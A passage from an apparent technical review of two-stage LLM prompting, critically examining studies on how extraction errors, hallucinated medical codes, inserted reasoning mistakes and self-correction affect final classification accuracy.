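Correct spans help little if the second stage fails for another reason. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked three models to assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms, to the medical phrases in hospital discharge summaries. Each code is a long number for one concept, such as a disease or a blood test. Each label applies to a phrase rather than a whole document, but the two steps are the same as in a two-stage prompt.

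In one setting, the models received the full note and a list of the correct phrases, and only had to supply the codes. In two others, they had to find the phrases themselves. One of these required the exact character positions of each phrase, which the models could rarely count correctly. The other required only the text of the phrase and whether it was the first, second or a later occurrence. The table shows how many of the models' codes did not exist in the current US edition of SNOMED CT.

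| Model | Model finds phrases and positions | Model finds phrases by their text | Correct phrases supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.8% | 17.8% | 19.3% |

Born and colleagues conclude that correct spans make the hallucinations worse, but the table supports this only weakly. With correct spans, the hallucination rate was higher than in the text-based setting for all three models, by at most 2.7 points. Compared with the setting that required positions, it was 2.1 points higher for GPT-5.2, half a point higher for Sonnet and practically identical for Opus.

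The small increases could come from a harder mix of phrases, since a model that finds its own phrases can leave out difficult ones, whereas a model given a list has to code them all. For example, a model might invent codes for 10% of easy phrases and 25% of hard ones. If 10% of the phrases it picks are hard, it invents 11.5% of its codes. If 30% of the phrases on the supplied list are hard, it invents 14.5%, even though the correct spans have not made it more likely to invent a code for any given phrase.

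The models missed many of the annotated phrases. Even Claude Opus 4.6 missed nearly half of them in the text-based setting. The phrases that most often received invented codes were largely the same in every setting, mainly abbreviations for blood measurements such as MCHC and RDW. Settling the question would require comparing the codes for only those phrases that the model coded both with and without the supplied list.

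The instructions also differed. When the models had to give positions, the prompt instructed them to write a row of zeros if they were uncertain or could not find a code. The prompt with the correct phrases did not include this option and required a code for every phrase, which may explain some of the extra invented codes.

Born and colleagues also report the share of distinct codes that were invented, counting each code once however often the model used it. The effect looks much larger on this measure. For GPT-5.2, the share rose from 19.5% in the position-based setting to 38.2% with correct phrases, but it fell for both Claude models. The share also tends to rise with the number of phrases coded, since real codes recur while most invented ones appear only a few times. GPT-5.2 found less than 10% of the annotated phrases in the position-based setting, so 19.5% is not a fair baseline.

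When given correct phrases, the models chose the right code 30% (GPT-5.2), 39% (Sonnet) and 45% (Opus) of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with their 68% to 72% precision in the text-based setting, because precision covers only the phrases a model reported. A model that codes only the ten easiest of a hundred phrases in a note can have high precision.

One measure, calculated the same way in every setting, divides the number of characters that both the model and the annotators assigned to a concept by the number that either assigned to it, then averages over concepts. On this measure, all three models did better with correct phrases than in the text-based setting. GPT-5.2 rose from 5.4% to 6.7%, Opus from 9.0% to 12.4%, and Sonnet from 4.8% to 8.0%. A variant that gives partial credit for related concepts rose by about 13 points for each model. Correct phrases therefore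 probably helped the models label more of the text correctly, but did not stop the models from inventing codes.

Nothing in the note could have prevented those invented codes, because a model has to recall a long number to code "MCHC", and marking the abbreviation does not help with that. Many of the invented codes failed SNOMED CT's simple built-in test, which checks that the last digit agrees with the others. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave codes from a separate vocabulary used for laboratory tests. Most of the errors, though, were real codes. When Opus was given correct phrases, about three quarters of its wrong codes were real codes for the wrong concept.

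Born and colleagues all work at Emtelligent or did the study with its researchers, and the company sells a competing system for this task. They used that system to add to the human annotations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed 13% of its suggestions. The "correct" phrases and codes therefore come partly from a specialist model, which Born and colleagues acknowledge favours Emtelligent's product. This could also lower the measured accuracy of the other models, which may have chosen reasonable codes that Emtelligent's system would not. The rate of invented codes is more trustworthy, because whether a code exists does not depend on the annotations. All three models have since had successors, which might have memorised more codes.

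Supplying candidate codes from outside almost eliminated invented codes. In a fourth setting, the models found the phrases themselves, a search program looked up five candidate codes for each phrase, and the models chose among them. GPT-5.2 then invented no codes, and the two Claude models invented one each. All three models did better on the character measure with these candidates than with the correct phrases. Opus, for example, scored 14.6% against 12.4%. However, their F1 scores were far lower than in the text-based setting, at 19% to 23% compared with 44% to 61%, so the search program may often have failed to offer the right code. Born and colleagues did not supply the correct phrases and the candidate codes together, which would have shown how much improving extraction helps when the models don't have to recall codes from memory.

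## What happens when errors are inserted on purpose

An experimenter can test whether a particular error can change the final label by inserting it into a correct intermediate output and rerunning the second stage with the same input. For the note about the father's diabetes, that would mean changing "diabetes: someone else" to "diabetes: present" and checking whether "no" becomes "yes". The experimenter repeats this over many texts and compares the final error rates with and without the inserted error. According to *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), a change in the error rate shows that the system is sensitive to that alteration, but not that the altered stage is the only source of its errors.

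### Captions before a yes-or-no question

*HIVE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a two-stage classification prompt. A model first writes a caption describing an input. A model then receives both the input and the caption and answers a yes-or-no question. In one task, the input is a molecule in text form and the question is whether it can pass from the blood into the brain. In another, the input is a picture of a skin lesion and the question is whether it is malignant. The researchers compared captions they classed as faithful with captions they classed as hallucinated.

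| Task | Model | Faithful caption | Hallucinated caption | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | GPT-4o | 61.7% | 68.3% | +6.7 |
| Molecules | GPT-3.5 | 60.8% | 57.5% | −3.2 |
| Molecules | Claude 3 Sonnet | 64.1% | 65.0% | +0.9 |
| Molecules | DeepSeek-V3 | 61.6% | 55.6% | −6.0 |
| Molecules | Mistral Large | 59.4% | 59.7% | +0.2 |
| Molecules | o3 | 73.3% | 59.5% | −13.8 |
| Molecules | DeepSeek-R1 | 70.5% | 58.9% | −11.7 |
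| Skin lesions | GPT-4o | 63.9% | 75.6% | +11.8 |
| Skin lesions | Claude 3 Sonnet | 54.2% | 61.0% | +6.8 |
| Skin lesions | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.2% | 67.9% | +0.7 |
| Skin lesions | Qwen-VL-Max | 58.7% | 75.6% | +16.9 |

All four models classified skin lesions better with hallucinated captions than with faithful ones. On the molecules, hallucinated captions raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. Accuracy dropped most for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which had more room to drop because they had been the most accurate with faithful captions.

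These results don't show that false information helps, because nobody took a correct caption and made it false. He and colleagues sampled several captions of each input with the same prompt and settings, then used the votes of three automatic detectors to label which were hallucinated. They define hallucination as anything the input cannot verify, so a caption that guesses the right diagnosis from a blurry picture could be labeled hallucinated. In their example, the faithful caption described a lesion's asymmetry and irregular borders, and the model wrongly called the lesion malignant. The hallucinated caption added a detail about blood vessels that suggested a harmless growth, and the model correctly answered "benign".

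As one control, the researchers sorted captions at random. The two groups then differed by at most 1.2 points, so the detectors had picked up something that matters for the answer. That could still be a guess at the diagnosis or a more decisive style, rather than falsehood itself. The detectors agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 180 captions.

In another test, He and colleagues masked the invented words that a model had relied on, using only the lesions it had classified correctly with the hallucinated caption but not without it. Accuracy on those cases fell from nearly 100% to 38%. But some of the correct answers they selected will have been luck, so accuracy would probably have fallen somewhat on any rerun. They could have measured that drop by masking the same number of other words.

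The effect also depends heavily on how the captions were produced. GPT-4o gained 11.8 points on skin lesions with hallucinated captions of up to 256 tokens, generated at a temperature of 0.6 (temperature controls how random the output is). The captions lowered accuracy by 5.1 points at a temperature of 0.3, by 2.1 points with a limit of 128 tokens, and by 0.5 points with a limit of 1,024. The main results use the combination that gave the largest gain on this task, so they probably overstate what a developer would see with settings chosen in advance.

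He and colleagues also looked at hallucinations in the reasoning that models wrote after the question. They grouped the answers by where the first hallucination appeared. The table gives the accuracy of answers without hallucinations and, for each other group, the difference from that accuracy in points.

| Task and model | No hallucination | First one early | First one in the middle | First one late |
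|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules, GPT-4o | 65.2% | +23.1 | −15.2 | +8.2 |
| Molecules, Claude 3 Sonnet | 52.9% | +21.4 | +44.9 | +43.1 |
| Skin lesions, GPT-4o | 78.5% | +13.8 | +4.2 | +5.3 |
| Skin lesions, Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.1% | +4.0 | +10.1 | +16.4 |

This analysis is observational. The models produced these hallucinations themselves, so the groups may contain inputs of different difficulty, and the differences between groups may have nothing to do with position. He and colleagues conclude that early hallucinations tend to go with larger improvements, which is true for GPT-4o but not for Claude, whose early group improved least on both tasks. Claude also classified at least 80% of skin lesions correctly in every group here, compared with 54% and 61% in the main experiment, so the two analyses must have used different samples or settings.

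### False figures in a chain of agents

*The Hallucination Snowball* describes a cleaner insertion of errors, although the final output is a written financial analysis rather than a classification. Four agents (language models with assigned roles) work in sequence. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the result for consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text, so only the researcher has access to the filings.

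The experimenters altered 346 of the researcher agent's figures across 140 questions, two or three per question. A program shifted dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. The experimenters then compared pipeline runs with no checks, runs with a check of the final report, and runs with a check after every agent. A fixed program did the checking by comparing numbers with reference values. All four agents in this comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

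| Outcome | No checks | Final check | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no surviving false figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality of the report (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper cites this as evidence that the timing of a check matters more than the method. However, the final check could only flag false figures, not correct them, so it couldn't lower the survival rate. The difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is probably random variation between runs. The checks at the handoffs, by contrast, passed corrections on to the next agent. The experiment therefore shows that correcting figures early works well, but it didn't test whether a final check would also work if someone sent the flagged report back for revision.

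Even without checks, about two fifths of the false figures disappeared. They were still present in 92.2% of cases after the analyst, 65.9% after the writer and 60.7% after the reviewer. The biggest drop came when the writer condensed the analysis, which suggests the writer left figures out without noticing they were wrong. Leaving out a false figure doesn't undo its effects. If the analyst has already used it to calculate a growth rate, the wrong growth rate can stay in the report.

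Corrections sometimes had a similar result. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught a false figure, the next agent dropped the figure without supplying the correct one. In a classification pipeline, this would turn a wrong span into an omitted one, which might or might not correct the final label.

To predict survival, the paper's Markov model multiplies three "escape probabilities":

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

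This formula predicts that 10.6% of false figures survive when there is a check at each handoff, compared with the 16.2% observed. Each escape probability is the share of the 346 figures that the check at that handoff failed to detect, so it does not account for whether the next agent used the figure. Without a checker, every figure would escape at every handoff and the formula would predict 100% survival, but the observed rate was 60.7%.

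The multiplication is also valid only if the checks miss figures independently, and they mostly missed the same ones. The first check caught 75.4% of the false figures, and all three together caught 76.9%. The later checks caught only about 5 of the 85 figures that the first had missed, and 23.1% got past all three, more than twice the predicted share. Fewer than that reached the final report, presumably because the agents dropped some. The paper attributes the gap between 10.6% and 16.2% to checks that missed reformatted numbers, but the three escape probabilities already include those misses.

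The pipeline without checks gives a better estimate of how often each agent passed on a false figure it received. Dividing each stage's rate by the previous stage's gives about 95% for the analyst, 71% for the writer and 92% for the reviewer.

Whether a surviving false figure would change the class depends on the question. In the paper's example, a false cost of $71.2 billion replaces the true $63.1 billion, and the analyst reports that costs rose by 8.3%. Taken at face value, the false cost and the 8.3% rise imply costs of about $65.7 billion the year before, so with the true figure costs would have fallen by 4%. The false figure would therefore lead to the wrong label "costs rising" but would not affect the label "costs above $50 billion".

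### Replacing one error with another

Sadi and colleagues replaced the first wrong fact in an answer with either a true fact or another false one, then let the model continue. The share of answers with later errors roughly halved in both cases. Among the 97 answers where neither replacement led to a refusal, 54.6% had no later error after the true fact and 60.8% had none after the false one, a difference well within chance. The continuations were about as long as before, so the models had not avoided errors by writing less.

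The false replacement may have worked because it broke up a chain of claims that depended on the original error. The way the researchers selected answers could also explain much of the improvement. They started with 600 answers from three models and kept 111 in which the model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. Nearly all of those answers therefore contained later errors, and almost any change that made the model write a new continuation would likely have reduced the number of those errors.

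The same thing can happen when an evaluator substitutes gold annotations only on texts that the pipeline got wrong. The control described earlier, a different wrong extraction in the same format, is most useful here. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, gold annotations produced a net gain of 30 correct labels. If other wrong extractions produced a net gain of 10, only 20 of the 30 would be due to the annotations being correct.

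When there are few possible labels, a wrong replacement can still lead to the right final label. If the model extracted "diabetes: present" from the note about the father, "diabetes: absent" is also wrong, because the correct entry is "someone else". But it leads to the correct final label, "no", so the control condition would look like a repair. An entry such as "type 2 diabetes: present" would be a better replacement, because it is wrong in a different way and still leads to "yes".

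In a separate experiment, Sadi and colleagues inserted a false statement among true ones and asked 14 small models, each with at most 3 billion parameters, about the fact it misstated. Nine models used attention, as most current language models do, and five used a different design called a state-space model. In the longer texts, attention models with at least 410 million parameters repeated the falsehood at least 93% of the time, even when both models in a matched pair had answered correctly without the text. State-space models of similar size did so much less often. The worked examples in the prompt told the models to answer only from the text, so repeating the falsehood was also consistent with the instructions. Telling a second-stage model to "use only the extracted list" could have the same effect.

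### When a rule does the second step

If a program, rather than a language model, turns intermediate answers into a final result, an experimenter can work out exactly how an error spreads. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2026) studies LogMap, a program that matches concepts between two catalogues, such as those of mouse and human anatomy. LogMap decides most pairs itself and asks an outside source about the ones it is unsure of. For that source, the researchers used either a language model or a simulation that gave wrong answers at random, at rates from 0% to 30%.

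Even with 30% wrong answers, LogMap did better than it did alone. Judging by the published rates, LogMap alone was wrong on about 41% of the uncertain pairs across all nine tasks, so answers that are wrong 30% of the time are an improvement. In the mouse and human task, for example, it accepted all 259 uncertain pairs, and 94 were false matches. Whether an intermediate error rate is tolerable therefore depends on how well the program would do without the intermediate answers.

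The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was wrong on about a quarter of these pairs, and LogMap's results with it were mostly similar to those with a simulated error rate of 20%. The two exceptions were a task where Gemini was wrong on about 36% of the pairs and did worse than the simulation, and one where it was wrong on about 10% and did better. The final scores changed much less than the intermediate ones. With Gemini's answers, LogMap's average F1 rose only from 0.737 to 0.749, because most pairs were never in doubt.

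A rule that infers new answers from earlier ones can also multiply errors. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, studied programs that ask a language model whether two records refer to the same thing, and skip any question whose answer follows from earlier ones. Suppose records A, B and C all describe one paper. If the model correctly says that A matches B and then wrongly says that B differs from C, the program concludes without asking that A differs from C, so one wrong answer leads to two wrong decisions.

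With more records, the damage depends on where the wrong answer falls. If it splits m records of the same paper into groups of k and m − k, every pair with one record in each group is wrong:

wrong pairs = k · (m − k)

If a wrong answer splits one record off from a group of eight, it creates 1 × 7 = 7 wrong pairs, and if it splits the group in half, it creates 4 × 4 = 16. A wrong answer to a question that the program skips creates no wrong pairs. When errors fall at random, the safest order is to compare one record with all the others first, because a single wrong answer then splits off only one record. With this order, a wrong answer creates fewer than two wrong pairs on average across all possible questions, including the skipped ones.

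Gui and Shen tested this on real citation records with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that got 6.6% of the pairs wrong. They divided the number of wrong pairs at the end by the number there would have been if the program had asked every question and kept the answers. The ratio was 2.19 when the program asked in random order, 1.37 when it compared one record with all the others first, and 0.85 when it started with the most similar pairs. In that last order, the rule removed more errors than it added because the model was right about similar pairs far more often, and those answers settled many harder questions that it would have got wrong.

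The model gave the same answers in all three cases, so nobody could have predicted the final number of errors from its error rate alone. The same would be true of a two-stage prompt in which a rule uses one extracted span to determine several later decisions.

### Mistakes in a chain of thought

Researchers began inserting errors into written reasoning before they did so in extraction pipelines. According to Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 to test whether models' conclusions were consistent with their reasoning steps. An unchanged answer is ambiguous because the model may have corrected the error or may never have relied on that step. Later experiments often let the model continue reasoning after the error, so that a correction becomes visible. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), for example,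 the experimenters put an unhelpful thought at the start of a model's reasoning and left the reasoning unfinished.

How much damage a mistake does depends on its type and on the model. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school mathematics problem, either correct or altered, and had them finish it. They used 100 problems for each of five alterations:

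- A false equation, such as 9 × 4 = 15, cut the accuracy of small models by 50–60%, but did much less harm to large ones.
- Missing steps cost small models about 10%.
- A false equation attributed to the problem's author, next to the correct one, also cost small models about 10%.
- Irrelevant extra statements cost at most 6%, even in the smallest models.
- A change of units, such as minutes to seconds, cost even medium-sized models more than 5%, although the converted value was correct.

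The first, second and fourth correspond loosely to mislabelled, omitted and irrelevant invented spans, and the order of severity is what one would expect if errors matter mainly when the answer depends on them. The result for missing steps is harder to interpret because the prompt then required an immediate answer, which left the model no room to fill the gap. The change of units shows that a correct intermediate output can still cause a wrong answer if its form is unexpected.

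Models trained to reason at length recover well from inserted errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the reasoning of nine open models at five points and inserted, among other things, a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. Each model then continued eight times from each interruption. In most settings, the models still answered nearly all problems correctly in at least five of the eight continuations. They often wrote "Wait" and then rejected the inserted text.

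The researchers used only problems that all the models had already solved, which makes recovery easier because the models could evidently reach the right answers. Recovery also took more reasoning. An inserted wrong step made the rest of QwQ-32B's reasoning 16% longer on average, and the Wikipedia passage made it 167% longer.

The alteration that lowered accuracy most consistently was a paraphrase that kept the content correct but removed expressions of doubt. The models then continued in the same confident style, checked themselves less and often stopped sooner. A clean, confident list of extracted spans might similarly discourage checking, though this study didn't test that.

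von Recum and colleagues also had one model start the reasoning and another finish it after the interruption. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 65% of the problems when it continued its own reasoning and 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's. QwQ-32B solved 99% with its own reasoning and 97% with the small model's. The model that finished the work mattered far more than the one that started it. If this carries over to two-stage prompts, a developer who can afford only one strong model should use it for the second stage, provided that stage also receives the source text.

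The studies disagree about whether early or late errors do more harm. von Recum and colleagues found that early interruptions tended to hurt more. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports the opposite for Qwen2.5-7B, which does not reason at length by default. A wrong number in the second step of a four-step solution lowered accuracy by 15%, and one in the last step lowered it by 52%. The likely reason is how much the model could still write after the error. A reasoning model interrupted near the end can go back and start again, but a model that has just written a wrong final sum usually goes straight to the answer. In a two-stage prompt with no reasoning in between, the label comes right after the extraction, so an extraction error is more like an error in the last step.

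It also matters who appears to have made the mistake. Tsui gave 14 open models without built-in reasoning the same error in two places, once in the user's message and once as the start of the model's own response. The measure is:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in its own response / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Tsui measures a model's blind spot as the relative drop in accuracy when an error comes from the model itself instead of the user. A model whose accuracy fell from 60% to 21% would have a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Lu and colleagues had found that DeepSeek-R1 accepted its own false claims more often than false claims in the question, but the two sets of claims were different. Tsui used the same claims in both cases, so differences in plausibility can't explain the gap.

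This favors splitting a two-stage prompt into separate calls. The second call receives the extraction in the user's message, where a model is more likely to correct an error in it than in a single response, where the extraction is part of the model's own text. For single responses, Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%.

### Whether artificial errors resemble natural ones

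An insertion experiment predicts the damage from a model's own errors only if the inserted errors behave similarly, and often they don't. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models in the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Many inserted errors are easy to catch because they interrupt work the model can do. A model's own errors are more likely to occur where it lacks the knowledge to avoid them, and it still lacks that knowledge when it checks for errors.

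Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to notice and correct mistakes that a program had inserted into multiplication and Sudoku solutions. They then compared the models' performance on inserted mistakes with their performance on mistakes made by a model trained only on correct solutions.

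| Model and task | Inserted mistakes noticed | Natural mistakes noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the bottom row, the model corrected 99% of the inserted mistakes but only 40% of the natural ones. The models had trained on inserted mistakes, which gave them an advantage on those mistakes that an ordinary model would not have. But the wording of the mistakes can't explain the gap, because for multiplication the program could reproduce at least 95% of a sample of natural mistakes digit for digit. The gap must come from where the mistakes occur, since the program inserted them at random steps while the models made their own at the steps they found hard.

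The altered financial figures in *The Hallucination Snowball* were also artificial because they were shifted at random. Language models without access to the source detected 71–98% of the altered percentages but only 49–86% of the altered dollar amounts, because many of the shifted percentages were obviously implausible. A model that misreads a table is more likely to return a real figure from the wrong row or year, which would look plausible. Random shifts could therefore make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are.

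Artificial errors make recovery look too easy in these cases, but they can also make it look too hard. In the record-matching experiment, Gui and Shen kept the number of wrong answers the same but moved them to random pairs. The ratio for the order that starts with similar pairs, the best of the three, rose from 0.85 to 3.48, about as bad as the random order's 3.55. The model's own mistakes had mostly been about dissimilar pairs, which the program rarely needed to ask about, whereas random errors affected the important questions as often as the others.

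Lushnei and colleagues acknowledge that simulating a human expert with evenly spread errors is unrealistic. Their simulation still predicted the effect of a real model's errors fairly well, perhaps because most of LogMap's questions affected the result to a similar degree. When a few spans decide the label, as in many clinical notes, a simulation that places errors at random is more likely to mispredict their effect.

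An evaluator can avoid inventing errors by running the first stage several times on each text and keeping one right and one wrong extraction. Both extractions then come from the model itself and from the same text, so the text's difficulty can't explain a difference in the final labels. He and colleagues obtained their captions in much the same way but sorted them with imperfect detectors, whereas an evaluator with gold annotations could sort extractions more reliably. The method works only for texts on which the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the evaluator still has to get the correct extraction from another source.

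## Whether splitting the task or reviewing its first stage improves accuracy

The simplest way to find out whether a two-stage prompt is worth using is to run it and a single prompt on the same texts. The comparison gives the net result of easier subtasks and first-stage errors, but not the cause of any particular mistake. In the earlier notation, p is the share of texts with a wrong extraction, a is the final error rate on those texts, and b is the rate on the others. If a is larger than b, a two-stage prompt beats a single prompt with error rate e when

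p < (e − b) / (a − b)

In the example of 1,000 texts, the two-stage prompt misclassifies 30% of texts when the extraction is wrong (a = 0.30) and 10% when it is right (b = 0.10). It is more accurate than a single prompt that misclassifies 18% of texts as long as fewer than 40% of its extractions are wrong. If the single prompt misclassifies 15%, that limit falls to 25%, and the two-stage prompt in the example, with 30% of its extractions wrong, would be less accurate.

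### Personal data in web traffic

*Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (Cory and Küpper, 2026) compares two-stage and one-stage prompting on messages that apps send to servers, which can contain personal data such as an email address or a heart rate. In the two-stage version, a model first lists the types of personal data in a message and then extracts values of only those types. In the one-stage version, it finds and labels the values in a single step. The two-stage version assigns labels before extracting spans, the reverse of the usual order, but a mistake in the first stage can still spread to the second.

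They also tested a review step, in which the same model received the message and the annotations and could add, relabel or trim values. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. A value counts as correct only if its text and label both match exactly.

| Set of data types | One stage | Two stages | One stage, reviewed | Two stages, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy (general) | 93.8 | 94.4 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
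| mHealth (health apps) | 95.5 | 96.6 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| PlayStore (broad categories) | 80.6 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 79.7 |

Splitting the task helped slightly on two datasets. On PlayStore it found more of the values (83.5% instead of 81.2%), but a smaller share of what it returned was right (77.0% instead of 80.0%). The first step probably lowered this share, because 13% of the types it listed were not in the message. The second step could reject such a type by finding no value for it, but it did so for only roughly one false type in six, reducing false types from about 14 to about 12 for every 100 types actually present.

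The review step did not raise the score in any of the six comparisons. Cory and Küpper suggest that a model reviewing its own work repeats the assumptions behind its mistakes. That fits Tsui's finding that models rarely caught their own natural errors.

All these differences are about one point or less, and they come from one large open model, Qwen3.5-397B. Another model wrote the messages, which the researchers checked by hand. Real traffic is messier, so the first step might make more mistakes on it.

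Splitting the task can be worthwhile for speed even when accuracy hardly changes. The system in *Domain-Specific Query Understanding for Automotive Applications* (2026) also picks a category first, so its extraction prompt includes only the definitions and examples for that category. The shorter prompt made it 1.6 to 2.8 times as fast as single-step versions. Its developers acknowledge that an error in the category carries over into the extraction.

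### Clinical and biomedical text

In their mobility study, Liu and colleagues compared three ways of prompting Llama 3 on sections of clinical notes from three institutions. The baseline prompt asked whether each section described an impairment, normal function or neither for each of five kinds of mobility. The two alternatives first asked whether the section mentioned each kind of mobility, then whether that mobility was impaired. One used the same model for both steps, and the other used a separate model for each.

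Neither splitting the task nor reviewing its first stage consistently beat the baseline at finding the kinds of mobility mentioned. Better instructions helped more. Liu and colleagues read the baseline's mistakes on a training sample and wrote rules to prevent them, such as to ignore plans for future exercise. These rules raised F1 from 0.66, 0.64 and 0.52 at the three institutions to 0.73, 0.72 and 0.61. Splitting the task as well brought no consistent further gain.

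This comparison covers only the extraction step, so it doesn't show whether splitting the task improved the final impairment labels. The impairment scores don't show this either, because Liu and colleagues calculated them only on sections that actually mentioned the kind of mobility in question. If the first step wrongly reported a mention, the resulting impairment label did not count as an error. When the new rules improved extraction, impairment scores fell from 0.89 to 0.83 at the first institution and by a little less at the others. Liu and colleagues note that the refined prompt sometimes became too cautious and missed correct cases.

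The choice of gold annotation mattered more than any of the prompts. When Liu and colleagues counted clinically reasonable inferences as correct, extraction F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.89. Combining sections also reduced the effect of errors, probably because the same problem often appears in several places. Under the original, stricter annotations, F1 rose from 0.70 for sections to 0.82 for whole notes and 0.88 for patients.

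In *LLMs are not Zero-Shot Reasoners for Biomedical Information Extraction* (2024; published in the proceedings of *The 5th Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP*, 2025), Nagar, Schlegel and colleagues tested more elaborate prompts on biomedical classification and on finding named entities such as diseases. In the step-by-step version of the entity task, the model assigned a general label such as "body part" in the first stage and a more specific one in the second. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, and an entity counts as correct only if both its span and type are right.

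| Model | Classification, plain prompt | Classification, step by step | Classification, vote over several step-by-step answers | Entities, plain prompt | Entities, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 36.5 | 31.3 | 20.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9 | 30.6 | 24.6 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40.3 | 35.9 | 28.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 |

Nagar and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts lowered every model's classification score. The researchers conclude that plain prompts work better for both classification and finding entities, but the largest model was slightly better at finding entities when the task was split into two stages. These models are now old and could barely do the entity task, so the sizes of the differences are weak evidence about current models.

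*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* later covered 95 models and 87 clinical text tasks in nine languages, and reached a similar conclusion: writing out the reasoning makes answers easier to interpret but can make them less reliable. Both papers compare reasoning with no reasoning. Developers no longer have that choice with models that always think before answering, but they can still choose whether to prescribe the steps.

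### Which intermediate steps help

The content of an intermediate step can affect accuracy. In *Chain of Thought with Explicit Evidence Reasoning for Few-shot Relation Extraction*, Ma, Li and Zhang (2023) asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to identify the relation between two marked entities in a sentence. The model first wrote what kind of thing each entity was, then cited the words that showed the relation. Removing the two entity steps lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.4 points on sentences from Wikipedia and 5.2 to 7.6 points on medical sentences.

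For a sentence about a railway bridge that crosses the river Daugava, the model chose "located in or next to body of water" when it used generic reasoning. It correctly chose "crosses" after noting that one entity was a bridge and the other a river. Generic reasoning could give worse results than no reasoning. When the prompt contained one example of each relation, accuracy on the medical sentences was as follows.

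| Number of possible relations | No reasoning | Generic reasoning | Reasoning with entity types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.4% | 78.3% | 85.4% |
| 10 | 68.0% | 66.0% | 76.1% |

The model did not have to find the entities, so it could not pick the wrong ones. In the more recent experiment by Vasile and colleagues, accuracy was lower when the model also had to find them. Naming the type of a known entity narrows the choice of relation with little risk, but having to find the entity adds another source of error.

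Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, tested a closer match to a two-stage text classification prompt. They asked seven models to name the fallacy in short texts from seven datasets. In one scheme, the model extracted the premises and conclusion, judged whether the premises supported the conclusion, and then named the fallacy. This scheme had the worst average rank of the seven schemes tested, at 5.84. A single prompt that defined the fallacies averaged 4.65. The best scheme, at 4.13, first had the model extract, summarize or infer something about the text, then asked for a general analysis.

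Extraction alone therefore doesn't explain the poor result. Pan and colleagues blame the middle question, which they say led the models to focus on whether the argument was valid instead of which fallacy it contained. A model could make that mistake even after extracting the premises perfectly. The scheme also did well with some small models, raising Llama 3 8B's F1 from 48.9 to 61.4 on one set of short answers to questions.

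Pan and colleagues report that multi-round prompts beat single prompts in 83.7% of their comparisons. But each time they compared the best of several multi-round schemes with the better of two single prompts, and the best of a larger group tends to look better by chance. Average rank is a fairer measure, and by that measure only some multi-round schemes do better than single prompts, and only modestly.

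*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) reports a larger gain, which calls for similar caution. GPT-4o-mini classified failures into 16 types, all from systems that search documents before answering. When it first chose the stage of the system at fault and then the type, it agreed with human annotators on the type 40.3% of the time, compared with 31.1% with a single prompt. The researchers had tried many designs and kept the one that agreed best with their annotations, which probably inflates the difference.

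Splitting the task seems to have improved accuracy by helping the model choose the stage, not the type within it. Agreement on the stage rose from 41.1% to 57.8% with the split. Each type belongs to one stage, so a wrong stage rules out the right type. Among failures where the stage was right, the type was right about 70% of the time with the split and 76% without it.

Splitting the task has also worked well when a program makes the final decision. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a model fills in the facts of a legal case and a program checks whether they satisfy every condition of a rule.

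| Task | Model | Model decides | Program decides from the model's extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay (94 cases) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 90.4% |
| Hearsay (94 cases) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 86.2% |
| Personal jurisdiction (50 cases) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| Personal jurisdiction (50 cases) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 98.0% |

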